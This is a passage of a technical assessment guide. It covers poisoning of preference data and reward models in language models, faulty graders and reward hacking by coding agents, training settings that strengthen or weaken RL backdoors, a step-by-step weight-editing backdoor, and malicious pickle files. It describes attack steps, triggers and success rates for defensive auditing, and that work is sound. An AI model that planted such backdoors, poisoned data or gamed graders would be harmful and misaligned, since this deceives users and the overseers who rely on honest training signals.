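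### How poisoned preferences reach a language model

The published attacks on reward models mostly concern language models, which companies commonly train on human preferences. A reward model $r$ gives a score to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training adjusts the scores to fit

$$P(y^{+}\text{ preferred to }y^{-}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

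If a reward model scores one response 2 points above another, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so an attacker doesn't need access to the scores. The attacker can promote a feature by adding training pairs in which the response labeled "better" has that feature.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, followed such pairs through the whole process:

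1. The attacker adds pairs whose preferred response speaks well (or badly) of a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, but otherwise resembles the original good response.
2. The reward model trains on all the pairs and learns to give such mentions a higher score.
3. The language model writes 32 responses to each prompt. The reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on it.
4. The language model now mentions the name more often, so the next round offers the reward model more such responses to pick.

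Researchers added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from votes on Reddit (1%), and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 (4.6%). They ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six names, two sentiments and two datasets. In 18 of them, the share of responses that mentioned the name with the intended sentiment kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attacks with praise, the name appeared favourably in at least 95% of the responses.

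The attack was easier because the language model had also imitated the poisoned responses before reinforcement learning began. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would work only if the language model already mentioned the name in more than about 5% of its responses, because a reward model can only reward what the language model produces.

### Results on newer models

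*Best-of-Venom* used no trigger, so anyone who tried the finished model would have noticed that it praised Coca Cola. Later experiments add a trigger phrase to hide the behaviour. Many also replace the reward model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, poisoned 3% of the pairs for 22 language models. Averaged over four target names, the trigger raised the rate at which a model mentioned the target by 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and 81.9 in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently safer. The effect also depended heavily on the trigger. In Llama-3-8B, "What do you think?" raised the rate for one name by 5.6 points, while "SUDO" raised it by 96.6. A team therefore learns little about its exposure by testing one trigger on one model.

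Fu and colleagues' fitted curves are a poor match for their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can alter a model substantially. For one name, the fitted rate at which Llama-3-8B mentions it is about 0.3% with 1% of the pairs poisoned, 4.5% with 3% and 79% with 5%.

The experiment closest to a current pipeline is by Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They trained Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 in two stages, first to imitate example responses and then to match preferences. The attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger sentence. The table shows the results for the smallest model trained with DPO.

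| Poisoned refusal examples (first stage) | Poisoned preference pairs (second stage) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

With a reward model and PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself. The effect of poisoning 2% of the refusal examples didn't last through clean PPO either. Combining the two attacks worked on the larger models, but not on the 1.7-billion-parameter one. *Best-of-Venom* suggests a likely reason. A model that always refuses produces no harmful responses for the poisoned reward model to reward, and training on the poisoned refusal examples makes it produce some.

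Sanderson and colleagues infer that testing each stage separately underestimates the danger, and their PPO results support this. Their claim that an attacker does best by splitting a fixed budget between the stages is weaker, because the percentages refer to different datasets. In the first stage, 0.5% is only about 22 of 4,500 refusal examples.

Other results with DPO are mixed. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack that poisoned 8% of the preference pairs for a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, remained effective through five passes over the data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the pairs had limited success. That attack was meant to teach the models a hostile opinion of AI, but the preference they learned carried over only partly to the text they generated. These experiments differ in model, trigger and target behaviour, so they don't establish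 a safe poisoning rate.

### Graders that reward the wrong answer

Training with an automatic grader involves no preference pairs for an attacker to poison, so Sanderson and colleagues call it essentially robust to preference poisoning. An attacker can still poison the training tasks. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes how a small amount of poisoned data planted a backdoor in a language model that learned from automatically checked answers, without a reward model.

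A grader can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose a script counts a delivery whenever the robot stops within a metre of the delivery point, and a thin shelf stands half a metre in front of that point. The robot can stop on the wrong side of the shelf and still receive the +10 reward. If that is quicker than driving round, the robot will learn to do this in training. Recalculating the reward would not reveal the fault, because the script is running as written and would give +10 again.

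A faulty grader is attractive to an attacker because a missing test looks like an oversight, and the attacker doesn't have to alter logs or stored records. Someone who contributes tests to a public collection could leave out the one that checks a security feature, and models trained against those tests could learn to skip that feature. But the attacker can't force this behaviour, since the policy first has to do it by chance.

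*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the effect of random grader errors with two rates. The false-positive rate $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate $\rho^{-}$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If a correct answer should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, the average difference between them is

$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

With rates of 10% and 20%, the training signal is 70% as strong as with a perfect grader. If $J$ falls below zero, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones.

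Errors in real graders are rarely random. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect on training by training the same small coding model twice on 250 programming tasks, once with rewards from the original tests (about three per task) and once with rewards from a newer set (about 105 per task). Zhang repeated each run with five random seeds.

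The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. Of the 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the newer tests, 47.57% contained real bugs. Zhang could not confirm a bug in the rest, some of which failed because of faults in the newer tests. On unseen tasks, the model trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, a difference within the margin of error. The share of wrongly rewarded answers also stayed flat during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The weak tests therefore seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones. Zhang limits this conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, and a more capable model might find faults that these models did not.

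In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined training data for larger coding agents, where tests had been used to select which episodes to keep. Rajan ran each agent's repair alongside the correct one, then used language models to judge whether any difference was a real error.

| Training data | Rewarded episodes checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
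| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

The first two rates exclude repairs identical to the correct one, so the shares of all rewarded episodes would be a little lower. No person labelled these cases, and the first figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% across different model reviews. Some of the errors matter for security. In one rewarded repair, a login service no longer required an encrypted connection, a fault that arose without an attacker but that an attacker might have wanted to introduce.

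### Checking preference pairs and reward models

One way to check a reward model is to measure how often it agrees with held-out, trusted preference pairs. With only ordinary pairs, this check would have missed the poisoning in *Best-of-Venom*. On the 44,000-pair dataset, clean and poisoned reward models both agreed with 71.8% of the ordinary test pairs.

Baumgärtner and colleagues compared responses containing the promoted name with the responses that people had originally preferred. The clean model chose the response with the name 22.2% of the time, and the poisoned models chose it 87.8% of the time. The held-out set should therefore include pairs that differ in one feature the team cares about, such as a brand, a political position or compliance with a harmful request. It should also include the same pairs with possible trigger phrases in the prompt. These tests work only for features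 that somebody thought to include. A team that downloads a finished reward model needs the same tests, since it may never see the pairs used to train it.

A second reward model, trained on pairs from another source, can help detect features that nobody thought to check. The team scores a sample of responses with both models and reads those on which the models disagree most. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's responses, it picked few with the promoted name in early rounds, but it did pick them once most responses contained the name. The comparison should therefore start with the first round of training and include responses from a model that was never trained on the suspect data.

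Baumgärtner and colleagues found that poisoned pairs are very similar to genuine ones, so looking for them is less promising. They recommend using different sources for the reward model's pairs and for the examples that the language model imitates. The PPO results of Sanderson and colleagues support this, since poisoning only one of the two datasets did not work.

### Checking graders and high-reward episodes

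Developers can test a grader by giving it answers they know are wrong. Rajan damaged correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks in simple ways, by scaling the numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with blanks. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table with its main results missing. The AI agents Rajan had told to cheat found none of these five faults. The robot's makers could alter a recorded delivery in the same way, by moving the final position behind a shelf or inserting a collision.

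Teams also ask language models to find wrong answers that the grader accepts. Rajan found such answers for 22.4% of 49 programming tasks with one model as the attacker, and for 57.8% with a stronger model. A low rate may therefore reflect a weak attacker instead of a strong grader. The team also needs to confirm that each accepted answer is wrong. When the stronger model could not see the correct repair, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were that repair.

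New tests need checking as well. Of the tests that a language model wrote to close these gaps, 61.9% failed on the correct repair. A second language model judged whether a new test would block a known wrong answer, and only 31 of the 61 "yes" verdicts that Rajan could verify were right. The team can run each new test to confirm that it accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one.

A second grader should score a sample of the answers that the first one accepted. Even a strict grader may reject an answer for irrelevant reasons, so *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) confirms cheating only if the answer passes the loose grader, fails the strict one and contains a known trick. This reduces false accusations, but it would miss honest-looking mistakes like those in Zhang's experiment, which contained no trick. A second grader should also score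 a sample of the rejected answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Such checkers commonly reject correct answers in mathematics, where one answer can take many forms.

Somebody should also examine high-reward episodes by hand. For the robot, this means watching its best-scoring runs. In coding tasks, every passing answer often earns nearly the same reward, so reviewers can't use the score to choose which answers to examine. Zhang's audit instead ranks tasks before training. It draws 16 answers per task from the model and counts those that pass the weak tests but fail the strong ones. The tasks it ranked worst were largely those that later gave the most reward for wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *SimHack* (2026) uses a similar method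 for loopholes that the researchers planted, with up to 1,024 answers per problem.

If 6.9% of rewarded episodes were wrongly rewarded, a random sample of 42 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the rate is 2.3%, the same chance requires a sample of about 129. Reviewers need to agree beforehand on what counts as cheating. For example, *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, classifies obtaining hidden test content or weakening an existing test as a hack. Downloading something from a code-hosting site only calls for a closer look, and writing a test that can never fail counts as misleading reporting by the agent.

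## Checking training techniques that strengthen or weaken backdoors

Some settings in the training code that affect how easily a network learns also make a backdoor easier or harder to plant. These settings include plasticity interventions, which are techniques that keep a network able to learn as training continues. An assessor needs to know which ones a pipeline uses, and won't find them by looking for hostile code, because researchers designed them for legitimate purposes.

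### Loss of plasticity

A neural network that has trained for a long time often becomes worse at learning anything new, even if it still does its old task well. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by turning two standard image collections into sequences of tasks. The problem appeared in many kinds of network. Combining a penalty on large weights with small random weight changes reduced it substantially.

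*AltNet* (2025) defines the condition by comparison: a network has lost plasticity if training can't improve it as effectively as it improves a freshly initialized network. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a subtraction, which in simplified form is

$$C = c(\theta_{\text{old}}) - c(\theta_{\text{fresh}})$$

Here $c$ is the error on some new data, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the old network's weights after training on that data, and $\theta_{\text{fresh}}$ is a new network's weights after the same training. Suppose the delivery robot's makers rearrange their shelves. If the old network reaches an error of 0.30 and a fresh one reaches 0.20, then $C$ is 0.10, and the makers would have done better to train a fresh network.

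Reinforcement learning is prone to loss of plasticity because the data keep changing as the policy improves. However, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that many measurements correlate with lost plasticity but nobody has clearly identified the causes.

Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested seven plasticity interventions and concluded that six weaken backdoors and only one, SAM, strengthens them, though their detailed results are more mixed. One might have expected every such intervention to help the attacker, because post-training injection also requires a trained network to learn something new.

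### The seven techniques

| Technique | What it does during training |
|---|---|
| Shrink and Perturb | Periodically blends every weight with a fresh random value. With a blend of 80% old and 20% new, a weight of 2.0 and a fresh value of 0.1 give 1.62. |
| Weight clipping | Limits every weight to a fixed range. With a limit of 0.5, a weight of 0.7 becomes 0.5. |
| Spectral normalization | Divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch an input. |
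| Weight decay | Adds a penalty for large weights to the training error, which pulls all weights towards zero. |
| Layer normalization | Rescales the values inside a layer to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The values 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. |
| ReDo | Finds neurons whose average output is tiny compared with the rest of their layer, and resets them. |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | Moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the error most, calculates the correction there, and applies it to the original weights. |

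Developers have good reasons to use these techniques. Layer normalization in particular has consistently helped across many experiments, and Klein and colleagues found that general methods like it often work better than those designed specifically to preserve plasticity.

### How the experiment worked

Ma and colleagues trained PPO agents on four classic control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and Pendulum), two physics tasks (Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker) and three robotic tasks (Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah). For these nine tasks, they defined 47 backdoor tasks, each of which pairs one or more false sensor readings with target actions. In one CartPole example, the false reading puts the cart at −4.8 and the target action is to push right. Twenty of the 47 contain more than one such pair.

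The experiments ran each of the 47 backdoor tasks under two threat models, with the backdoor planted either during initial training or in an already trained policy. They covered eight settings (no intervention and each of the seven interventions), four attacks (TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and the newer UNIDOOR) and three random seeds, for a total of 2 × 8 × 47 × 4 × 3 = 9,024 cases. Another 5,640 cases tested five combinations of interventions in the same way. All four attacks could also change the agent's action, which some of the original versions can't do, so those attacks were slightly stronger here than in their original form.

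The first tests had no attacker. Average benign task performance (BTP) was 0.989 without any of the seven techniques and between 0.977 and 0.991 with any one of them, so a developer would hardly notice the difference.

### Results during first training

When the attacker planted the backdoor during initial training, the interventions had little effect on most average attack success rates (ASRs). On the classic tasks, the average ASR was 0.698 without an intervention and between 0.676 and 0.720 with one. Layer normalization produced the largest change in any group, lowering the average on the robotic tasks from 0.595 to 0.455. Much of that drop came from the SleeperNets attack, whose ASR fell from 0.493 to 0.107.

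Ma and colleagues attribute the small effects to the timing of the interventions. A network that is still learning its proper task and the backdoor together can rebuild whatever an intervention disrupts, but a trained network is less able to.

A smaller experiment with other learning algorithms complicates this explanation. During initial training in Predator-Prey, a multi-agent game, layer normalization reduced UNIDOOR's ASR from 0.665 to 0.212 with the DDPG algorithm and from 0.654 to 0.007 with MADDPG, a related algorithm. In post-training injection with DDPG, the ASR barely changed, going from 0.405 to 0.417. The finding that interventions matter more after training may therefore be specific to PPO.

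### Results in post-training injection

The table shows average ASR and BTP when the attacker started from a trained policy.

| Setting | Classic ASR | Classic BTP | Physics ASR | Physics BTP | Robotic ASR | Robotic BTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 | 1.000 | 0.234 | 1.000 | 0.178 | 0.745 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 0.726 | 1.000 | 0.195 | 1.000 | 0.108 | 0.516 |
| Weight clipping | 0.604 | 0.871 | 0.276 | 0.873 | 0.096 | 0.544 |
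| Spectral normalization | 0.631 | 0.988 | 0.243 | 0.998 | 0.157 | 0.565 |
| Weight decay | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.251 | 1.000 | 0.163 | 0.611 |
| Layer normalization | 0.729 | 0.912 | 0.178 | 1.000 | 0.125 | 0.568 |
| ReDo | 0.736 | 0.984 | 0.213 | 1.000 | 0.152 | 0.605 |
| SAM | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.295 | 1.000 | 0.326 | 0.814 |

Ma and colleagues report that weight clipping, their strongest mitigation, lowered ASR by 17.46% on average. On the physics tasks, however, ASR rose from 0.234 to 0.276. In a separate test on those tasks with TrojDRL, all five clipping limits they tried left ASR higher than the 0.184 measured without clipping. They still describe the result as stable mitigation, because BTP fell to between 0.832 and 0.909. They can therefore use "mitigation" to mean that the backdoored policy does its ordinary task worse, which makes the attack easier to notice. A reader would more naturally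 take the word to mean that the trigger works less often.

TrojDRL was the most successful attack on the robotic tasks, and none of the six mitigating techniques lowered its ASR there. Its ASR was 0.344 without an intervention and ranged from 0.344 to 0.490 when one of the techniques was applied. The lower average ASRs on the robotic tasks come mainly from drops for UNIDOOR and SleeperNets.

SAM's effect was also uneven. It raised the robotic average from 0.178 to 0.326 and the physics average from 0.234 to 0.295, but lowered the classic average. Weighted by the number of backdoor tasks in each group, the overall rise was only about 3%. On the robotic tasks, most of the increase came from TrojDRL, which rose from 0.344 to 0.778, while SleeperNets fell slightly. The most consistent evidence against SAM comes from TrojDRL on the physics tasks, where five SAM settings all produced a higher ASR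 (0.291 to 0.403) with almost no loss of BTP.

Combining SAM with weight clipping and spectral normalization, which Ma and colleagues call SSW, raised the ASR on robotic tasks further, to 0.418. Average BTP also rose, to 0.915, so the policies were both more dangerous and better at passing ordinary tests. In Half Cheetah, UNIDOOR alone almost never worked, with an ASR of 0.004 and a BTP of 0.831. Adding SSW raised these to 0.767 and 1.000. On the physics tasks, SSW barely changed the average ASR, which was 0.237.

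### How much performance does mitigation cost?

The table suggests that on robotic tasks the six mitigating techniques reduce a backdoored policy's BTP from 0.745 to between 0.516 and 0.611. An honest developer wouldn't see this loss, since the same techniques barely reduce performance without an attack. A buyer could therefore treat the loss as a warning of a backdoor, but only with a clean policy for comparison. Without one, the buyer would get a worse-performing robot and no warning.

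Ma and colleagues explain the loss by suggesting that ordinary behaviour depends on many weights working together, while a backdoor needs only a few and can recover quickly. If so, a team that tries to clean a suspect policy by clipping or resetting it may damage its driving before removing the backdoor.

However, the published baseline BTP of 0.745 is doubtful, because the study's separate results for each robotic task don't average to the group figures for TrojDRL and BadRL without an intervention. They do for the other two attacks and for the combinations containing SAM. Using the separate results, the baseline BTP would be about 0.59, and most of the loss of BTP on robotic tasks would disappear. The baseline ASR would be 0.159 instead of 0.178, which wouldn't change the finding about SAM. The discrepancy doesn't affect the roughly 13% loss of BTP from weight clipping on the classic and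 physics tasks.

A second apparent error is in an experiment on optimized triggers. The experiment's results for BadRL under weight clipping are identical to the main results for Shrink and Perturb. In the main results, weight clipping *raised* BadRL's ASR on the physics tasks from 0.277 to 0.292. Before relying on a particular number, an assessor should recalculate it from the released data if possible.

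### Three proposed mechanisms

Ma and colleagues first propose that some techniques disrupt the backdoor's path through the network. A backdoor depends on a few neurons that matter little for the ordinary task. ReDo resets neurons that are idle in ordinary use, which may include some of these. Shrink and Perturb changes every weight slightly, and weight clipping reduces the large ones. Clipping changes few weights during initial training, when they are still small, but more in a trained policy, where they are larger. This explanation accounts for the fall in ASR on classic and robotic tasks but not the rise on physics tasks.

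The second mechanism concerns spectral normalization, weight decay and layer normalization, which make the network treat a triggered state more like an ordinary one. The researchers compared the weight changes that different states call for, using

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

where $g_i$ is the change that state $i$ calls for. A value near 0 means that learning from one state leaves the response to the other alone, while a value near 1 means that it alters both in the same way. In their example, the value for the triggered state was close to 0 without an intervention and close to 1 with spectral normalization. Each ordinary update then also disturbs the backdoor. If the delivery robot's response to a coloured square shares weights with its response to an empty aisle, every lesson about empty aisles changes it a little.

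The same measurement also has a less reassuring interpretation. Klein and colleagues explain that when nearly all such values are positive and of similar size, the network may no longer be able to tell its inputs apart, which could also explain why BTP fell. Deciding between the two explanations would require looking at the values for ordinary states that call for different actions.

The third mechanism is that SAM amplifies the backdoor's share of each update. Poisoned records are rare but all push the weights in nearly the same direction, which tends to be one in which the error changes sharply. SAM responds more strongly to such directions. In a simplified model, Ma and colleagues prove that it multiplies the influence of a poisoned record along this direction by

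$$1+\frac{\rho\,\lambda_b\,\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

where $\rho$ is the distance that SAM moves the weights before calculating its correction, $\lambda_b$ is the curvature of the error in the backdoor's direction, $g$ is the average gradient of the current batch of records, and $r$ is the part of it that comes from the ordinary task. With $\rho = 0.05$, $\lambda_b = 10$, $\lVert g\rVert = 1$ and $\lVert r\rVert = 0.8$, the factor is 1.32, so the record counts for about a third more. As the backdoor comes to dominate the batch, $r$ shrinks and the factor approaches 1.

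The proof covers only a single update. It assumes that all poisoned records push the weights in exactly the same direction and that the curvature along that direction is separate from that of the ordinary task. It does not require the direction to be malicious, so SAM should amplify a rare but legitimate signal, such as an emergency stop, in the same way.

### Pathological distance

To predict which combinations are dangerous, Ma and colleagues propose a measure called *pathological distance*. They rank the eight settings from 1 to 8 on three properties of the backdoored networks: weight size, effective rank (roughly, how many independent directions a layer uses) and the sharpness of the error. Each technique's three average ranks define a point, and the pathological distance between two techniques is the straight-line distance between their points.

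For weight decay, at (6.02, 3.15, 5.09), and layer normalization, at (5.68, 3.23, 4.70), the distance is

$$\sqrt{(6.02-5.68)^2+(3.15-3.23)^2+(5.09-4.70)^2}=\sqrt{0.2741}\approx 0.52$$

The two techniques affect a network in similar ways, and combining them changed little compared with using layer normalization alone. For combinations of three or more techniques, the researchers add up the distances between all pairs. The table shows the robotic results for the three combinations that include SAM.

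| Combination | Sum of distances | Average per pair | Robotic ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, ReDo, SAM | 9.43 | 3.14 | 0.368 |
| Weight clipping, layer normalization, SAM | 17.42 | 5.81 | 0.417 |
| Weight clipping, spectral normalization, SAM | 18.64 | 6.21 | 0.418 |

The sum of the pairwise distances rises as more techniques are combined, because there are more pairs and no distance can be negative. Two techniques make one pair, while seven make 21. Seven near-duplicates with an average distance of 0.52 would have a sum of 10.92, more than the first combination in the table. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs fixes this and doesn't change the order in the table, because all three combinations have the same number of pairs.

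Even with that correction, distance is a poor guide to ASR unless SAM is present. Weight clipping has an average rank of 1.28 for weight size and layer normalization has 5.68, so the two must be at least 4.40 apart, further than the average pair in the first combination. Used together without SAM, they left the robotic ASR at 0.165, slightly below the baseline. Ma and colleagues limit their prediction to combinations in which one technique disrupts the old pathways, another aligns the gradients and SAM stabilizes the result. That leaves three data points to support it, and two of them have practically the same ASR.

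A team can't easily calculate the distance for its own pipeline either, because the ranks depend on which other techniques were compared and come from networks that already had backdoors. The distance is a reasonable way to choose which combinations to test first, but a low value isn't a reason to skip testing.

Combining training techniques can also have unexpected effects when there is no attack. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise. Resetting parts of the network worked better alone than with layer normalization at every level of observation noise they tried.

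### Sharpness as a warning sign

Sharpness measures how abruptly a network's error rises when its weights change slightly. Ma and colleagues estimate it as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. They report that the range of sharpness values grew by 635.22% under attack. They attribute this growth to abrupt local changes caused by the network having to learn the trigger from a few records with unusual rewards. They suggest monitoring sharpness throughout training and investigating sudden spikes or drops.

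A wider range of sharpness values among backdoored networks isn't enough to build a detector, because two extreme runs can widen the range even if most backdoored networks look normal. A detector also needs a threshold, and sharpness ranged from −1.7 to 2.7 on one backdoor task but from about −25,800 to 36,400 on another. An alarm set for the first task would probably sound constantly on the second. The estimation method can also settle on a strongly negative curvature instead of the largest positive one. A program that treated −25,800 as very flat would miss an extreme value, so a team should record the size of the number as well as its sign.

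Klein and colleagues describe how sharpness increases as weights grow, which also happens during ordinary training, so false alarms are likely. SAM, by contrast, reduced the sharpness caused by backdoors to an average of 2.11% of its former level while making several of the attacks more successful. Low sharpness in a network trained with SAM is therefore no evidence that the network is clean.

The team must also be able to monitor training. In post-training injection, the attacker does the last round of training elsewhere, and a buyer gets only the finished weights. The buyer can still estimate sharpness, but the result depends on which data and error function they choose. For now, it is worth logging sharpness in a team's own training runs and comparing it with earlier runs of the same task. Methods for finding a backdoor in a finished policy have to use other signals.

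### Which settings to record and retest

The inventory should list each technique with its exact settings, such as the clipping limit or SAM's distance, and the training stages in which it was active. A team should take these from the configuration used in the training run, because libraries may turn on weight decay or normalization by default. A downloaded policy's file usually shows whether the network has normalization layers, but it may not show whether SAM was used.

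An attacker who retrains a published policy can change its original settings. Ma and colleagues point out that the attacker can drop weight clipping or ReDo with little effect on performance, whereas removing layer or spectral normalization usually ruins the policy. The attacker can also add SAM, so avoiding SAM doesn't protect the delivery robot's makers if somebody else retrains the policy after they upload it.

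A team's own training settings matter more when it fine-tunes a trained policy on data that someone may have poisoned. If the team downloads a clean policy and adapts it to its warehouse with a poisoned buffer, the backdoor enters during the team's own training run, under whatever techniques it chose. The published results don't justify banning SAM, but a change to SAM or to anything combined with it is a good reason to retest.

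The retest can use a harmless backdoor, such as one that makes the simulated robot stop when it sees a test pattern. The team plants it with and without the technique, using several random seeds, and compares ASR and BTP with a clean run. It should report each attack separately, because an average would have hidden what happened with TrojDRL. A lower ASR shows that the technique made this backdoor harder to plant, but it does not show whether the production policy already contains a backdoor.

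Results could be quite different for larger systems. The networks in the main study had layers of 64 neurons, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 weights per policy, and their triggers were single sensor readings, often set to extreme values. A robot with a camera needs a much larger network, and its trigger would be spread over many pixels. Techniques also vary in their details. Klein and colleagues describe a form of weight clipping that sets its limits from the range of each layer's initial random weights. They say it works only when those weights come from a uniform distribution, but Ma and colleagues initialized their weights differently.

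The techniques treat plasticity loss, which may not occur in the nine tasks. Agents trained without them scored 0.989, which leaves almost no room for improvement, and the study doesn't include the Atari games or harder simulated-body tasks in which researchers usually observe plasticity loss. Where plasticity loss holds back learning, a technique that restores plasticity might help the network learn a backdoor as well as its proper task. Developers of a large policy can find out whether it does only by repeating the comparison on their own network.

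## Checking downloaded policies, libraries and compute clusters

A policy file from an untrusted source can carry a backdoor in its weights, malicious code that runs when someone opens the file, or both. An assessor has to check for each separately, because a malware scan won't find a backdoor in the weights, and testing the policy's behavior won't reveal that code in the file has stolen a password.

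### A backdoor made by editing weights

For InfrectroRL, the weight-editing attack by Vyas and colleagues, the attacker needs only a copy of a published policy. The attacker alters a few weights and uploads the result under a deceptively similar name. On the delivery robot, the attack would go like this:

1. The attacker picks one neuron in the network's first layer to act as a switch, and removes its connections to everything except a small patch of the camera image.
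2. The attacker chooses a trigger to suit that neuron. Each pixel in the patch gets the extreme value that excites the neuron most, which is white for a positive connection and black for a negative one.
3. The attacker sets the neuron's threshold so that the exact trigger only just activates it.
4. In each later layer, the attacker picks a neuron that receives the signal and strengthens the connection, so the signal grows on its way through the network. At the output, it favours "forward" and suppresses every other action.

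Because the trigger consists of extreme values, any departure from it can only weaken the switch. For a state $s$, the switch's output works out as

$$q(s)=\max\Big(0,\ \lambda-\sum_{n}|w_n|\,|s_n-\Delta_n|\Big)$$

where the sum covers the pixels in the patch, $w_n$ is the weight on pixel $n$, $s_n$ is that pixel's current value, $\Delta_n$ is its value in the trigger, and $\lambda$ is the small output that the exact trigger produces. Suppose the patch has three pixels with weights of 2, −3 and 1, so that the trigger is white, black, white (1, 0, 1), and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the first pixel is a very light grey of 0.9, the sum is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. That is more than $\lambda$, so the output is zero. The later layers receive nothing from the switch, and the robot drives normally.

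This makes accidental activation unlikely, but it probably also makes the trigger hard to use on a real robot. Vyas and colleagues insert the trigger directly into the game's image, where every pixel can match exactly. A coloured square on a warehouse floor looks slightly different as distance and lighting change, so an attacker might also have to tamper with the camera's signal, for example through its driver.

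### What the edit costs in ordinary performance

The neurons that the attacker takes over can no longer perform their original function. Vyas and colleagues argue that, without the trigger, the backdoored policy has the same expected return as a copy of the original with those neurons removed. They also prove an upper limit on how much removing the neurons can reduce the return. One part of the limit grows with the difference between the states that the two policies lead to, and the other grows with the strength of the removed connections relative to the policy's usual randomness in choosing actions. The attack should therefore be hardest to notice when it takes over connections that the policy barely used.

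The proof assumes a fully connected network with a single hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, bounded rewards, and actions drawn from a bell curve of fixed width. Vyas and colleagues expect it to extend easily to more layers but leave convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, to future research. The proof also doesn't directly cover their experiments, because Atari games have a fixed set of actions instead of a continuous range. Finally, it calculates the effect of removing one input from the network, whereas the attack takes over neurons.

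Even where it applies, the limit is often too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so a limit of 100 is uninformative. The limit reaches 100 once the removed connections can shift the average action by half a standard deviation, even if both policies lead to the same states. An assessor should rely on the measured losses instead.

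The table shows results from 150 episodes per game, along with those of BadRL, an attack that needs access to the training run.

| Game | Clean data accuracy | Attack effectiveness rate | ASR | Clean data accuracy, BadRL | ASR, BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 99.25% | 99.70% | 100% |
| Breakout | 100% | 98.67% | 99.86% | 95.44% | 89.92% |
| Q*bert | 85.21% | 100% | 100% | 75.56% | 49.76% |
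| Space Invaders | 100% | 73.41% | 100% | 78.72% | 99.84% |
| Seaquest | 87.25% | 97.64% | 100% | 92.25% | 100% |
| Beam Rider | 94.36% | 75.63% | 100% | 95.21% | 100% |

InfrectroRL's attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.25% in every game, and the attack remained effective against both published defences that Vyas and colleagues tried. The damage to ordinary performance varied more between games. A buyer who knew what a clean policy scores would probably notice the 15% loss in Q*bert or the 13% loss in Seaquest, but would probably see nothing unusual in the scores for Pong, Breakout or Space Invaders. The published averages have no margins of error, so small differences between the two attacks may be due to chance.

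Complete control over the action didn't always ruin the score. In Space Invaders, the triggered policy took the target action every time but kept about a quarter of its return. In four of the games, the attacker's choice of action made little difference. Vyas and colleagues suggest this is because repeating any single action leaves the player stuck in a corner or on the spot. The choice would matter more for a warehouse robot, which could injure someone if it kept driving forward but would only be a nuisance if it kept stopping.

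### Files that run code when they are opened

Python programs often save their objects in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs a system command. Opening the file is much like running a program written by whoever made the file. Unsafe deserialization in machine learning usually happens through pickle files. The file can still produce a working policy after the hostile code has run, so the engineer who opened it sees nothing unusual.

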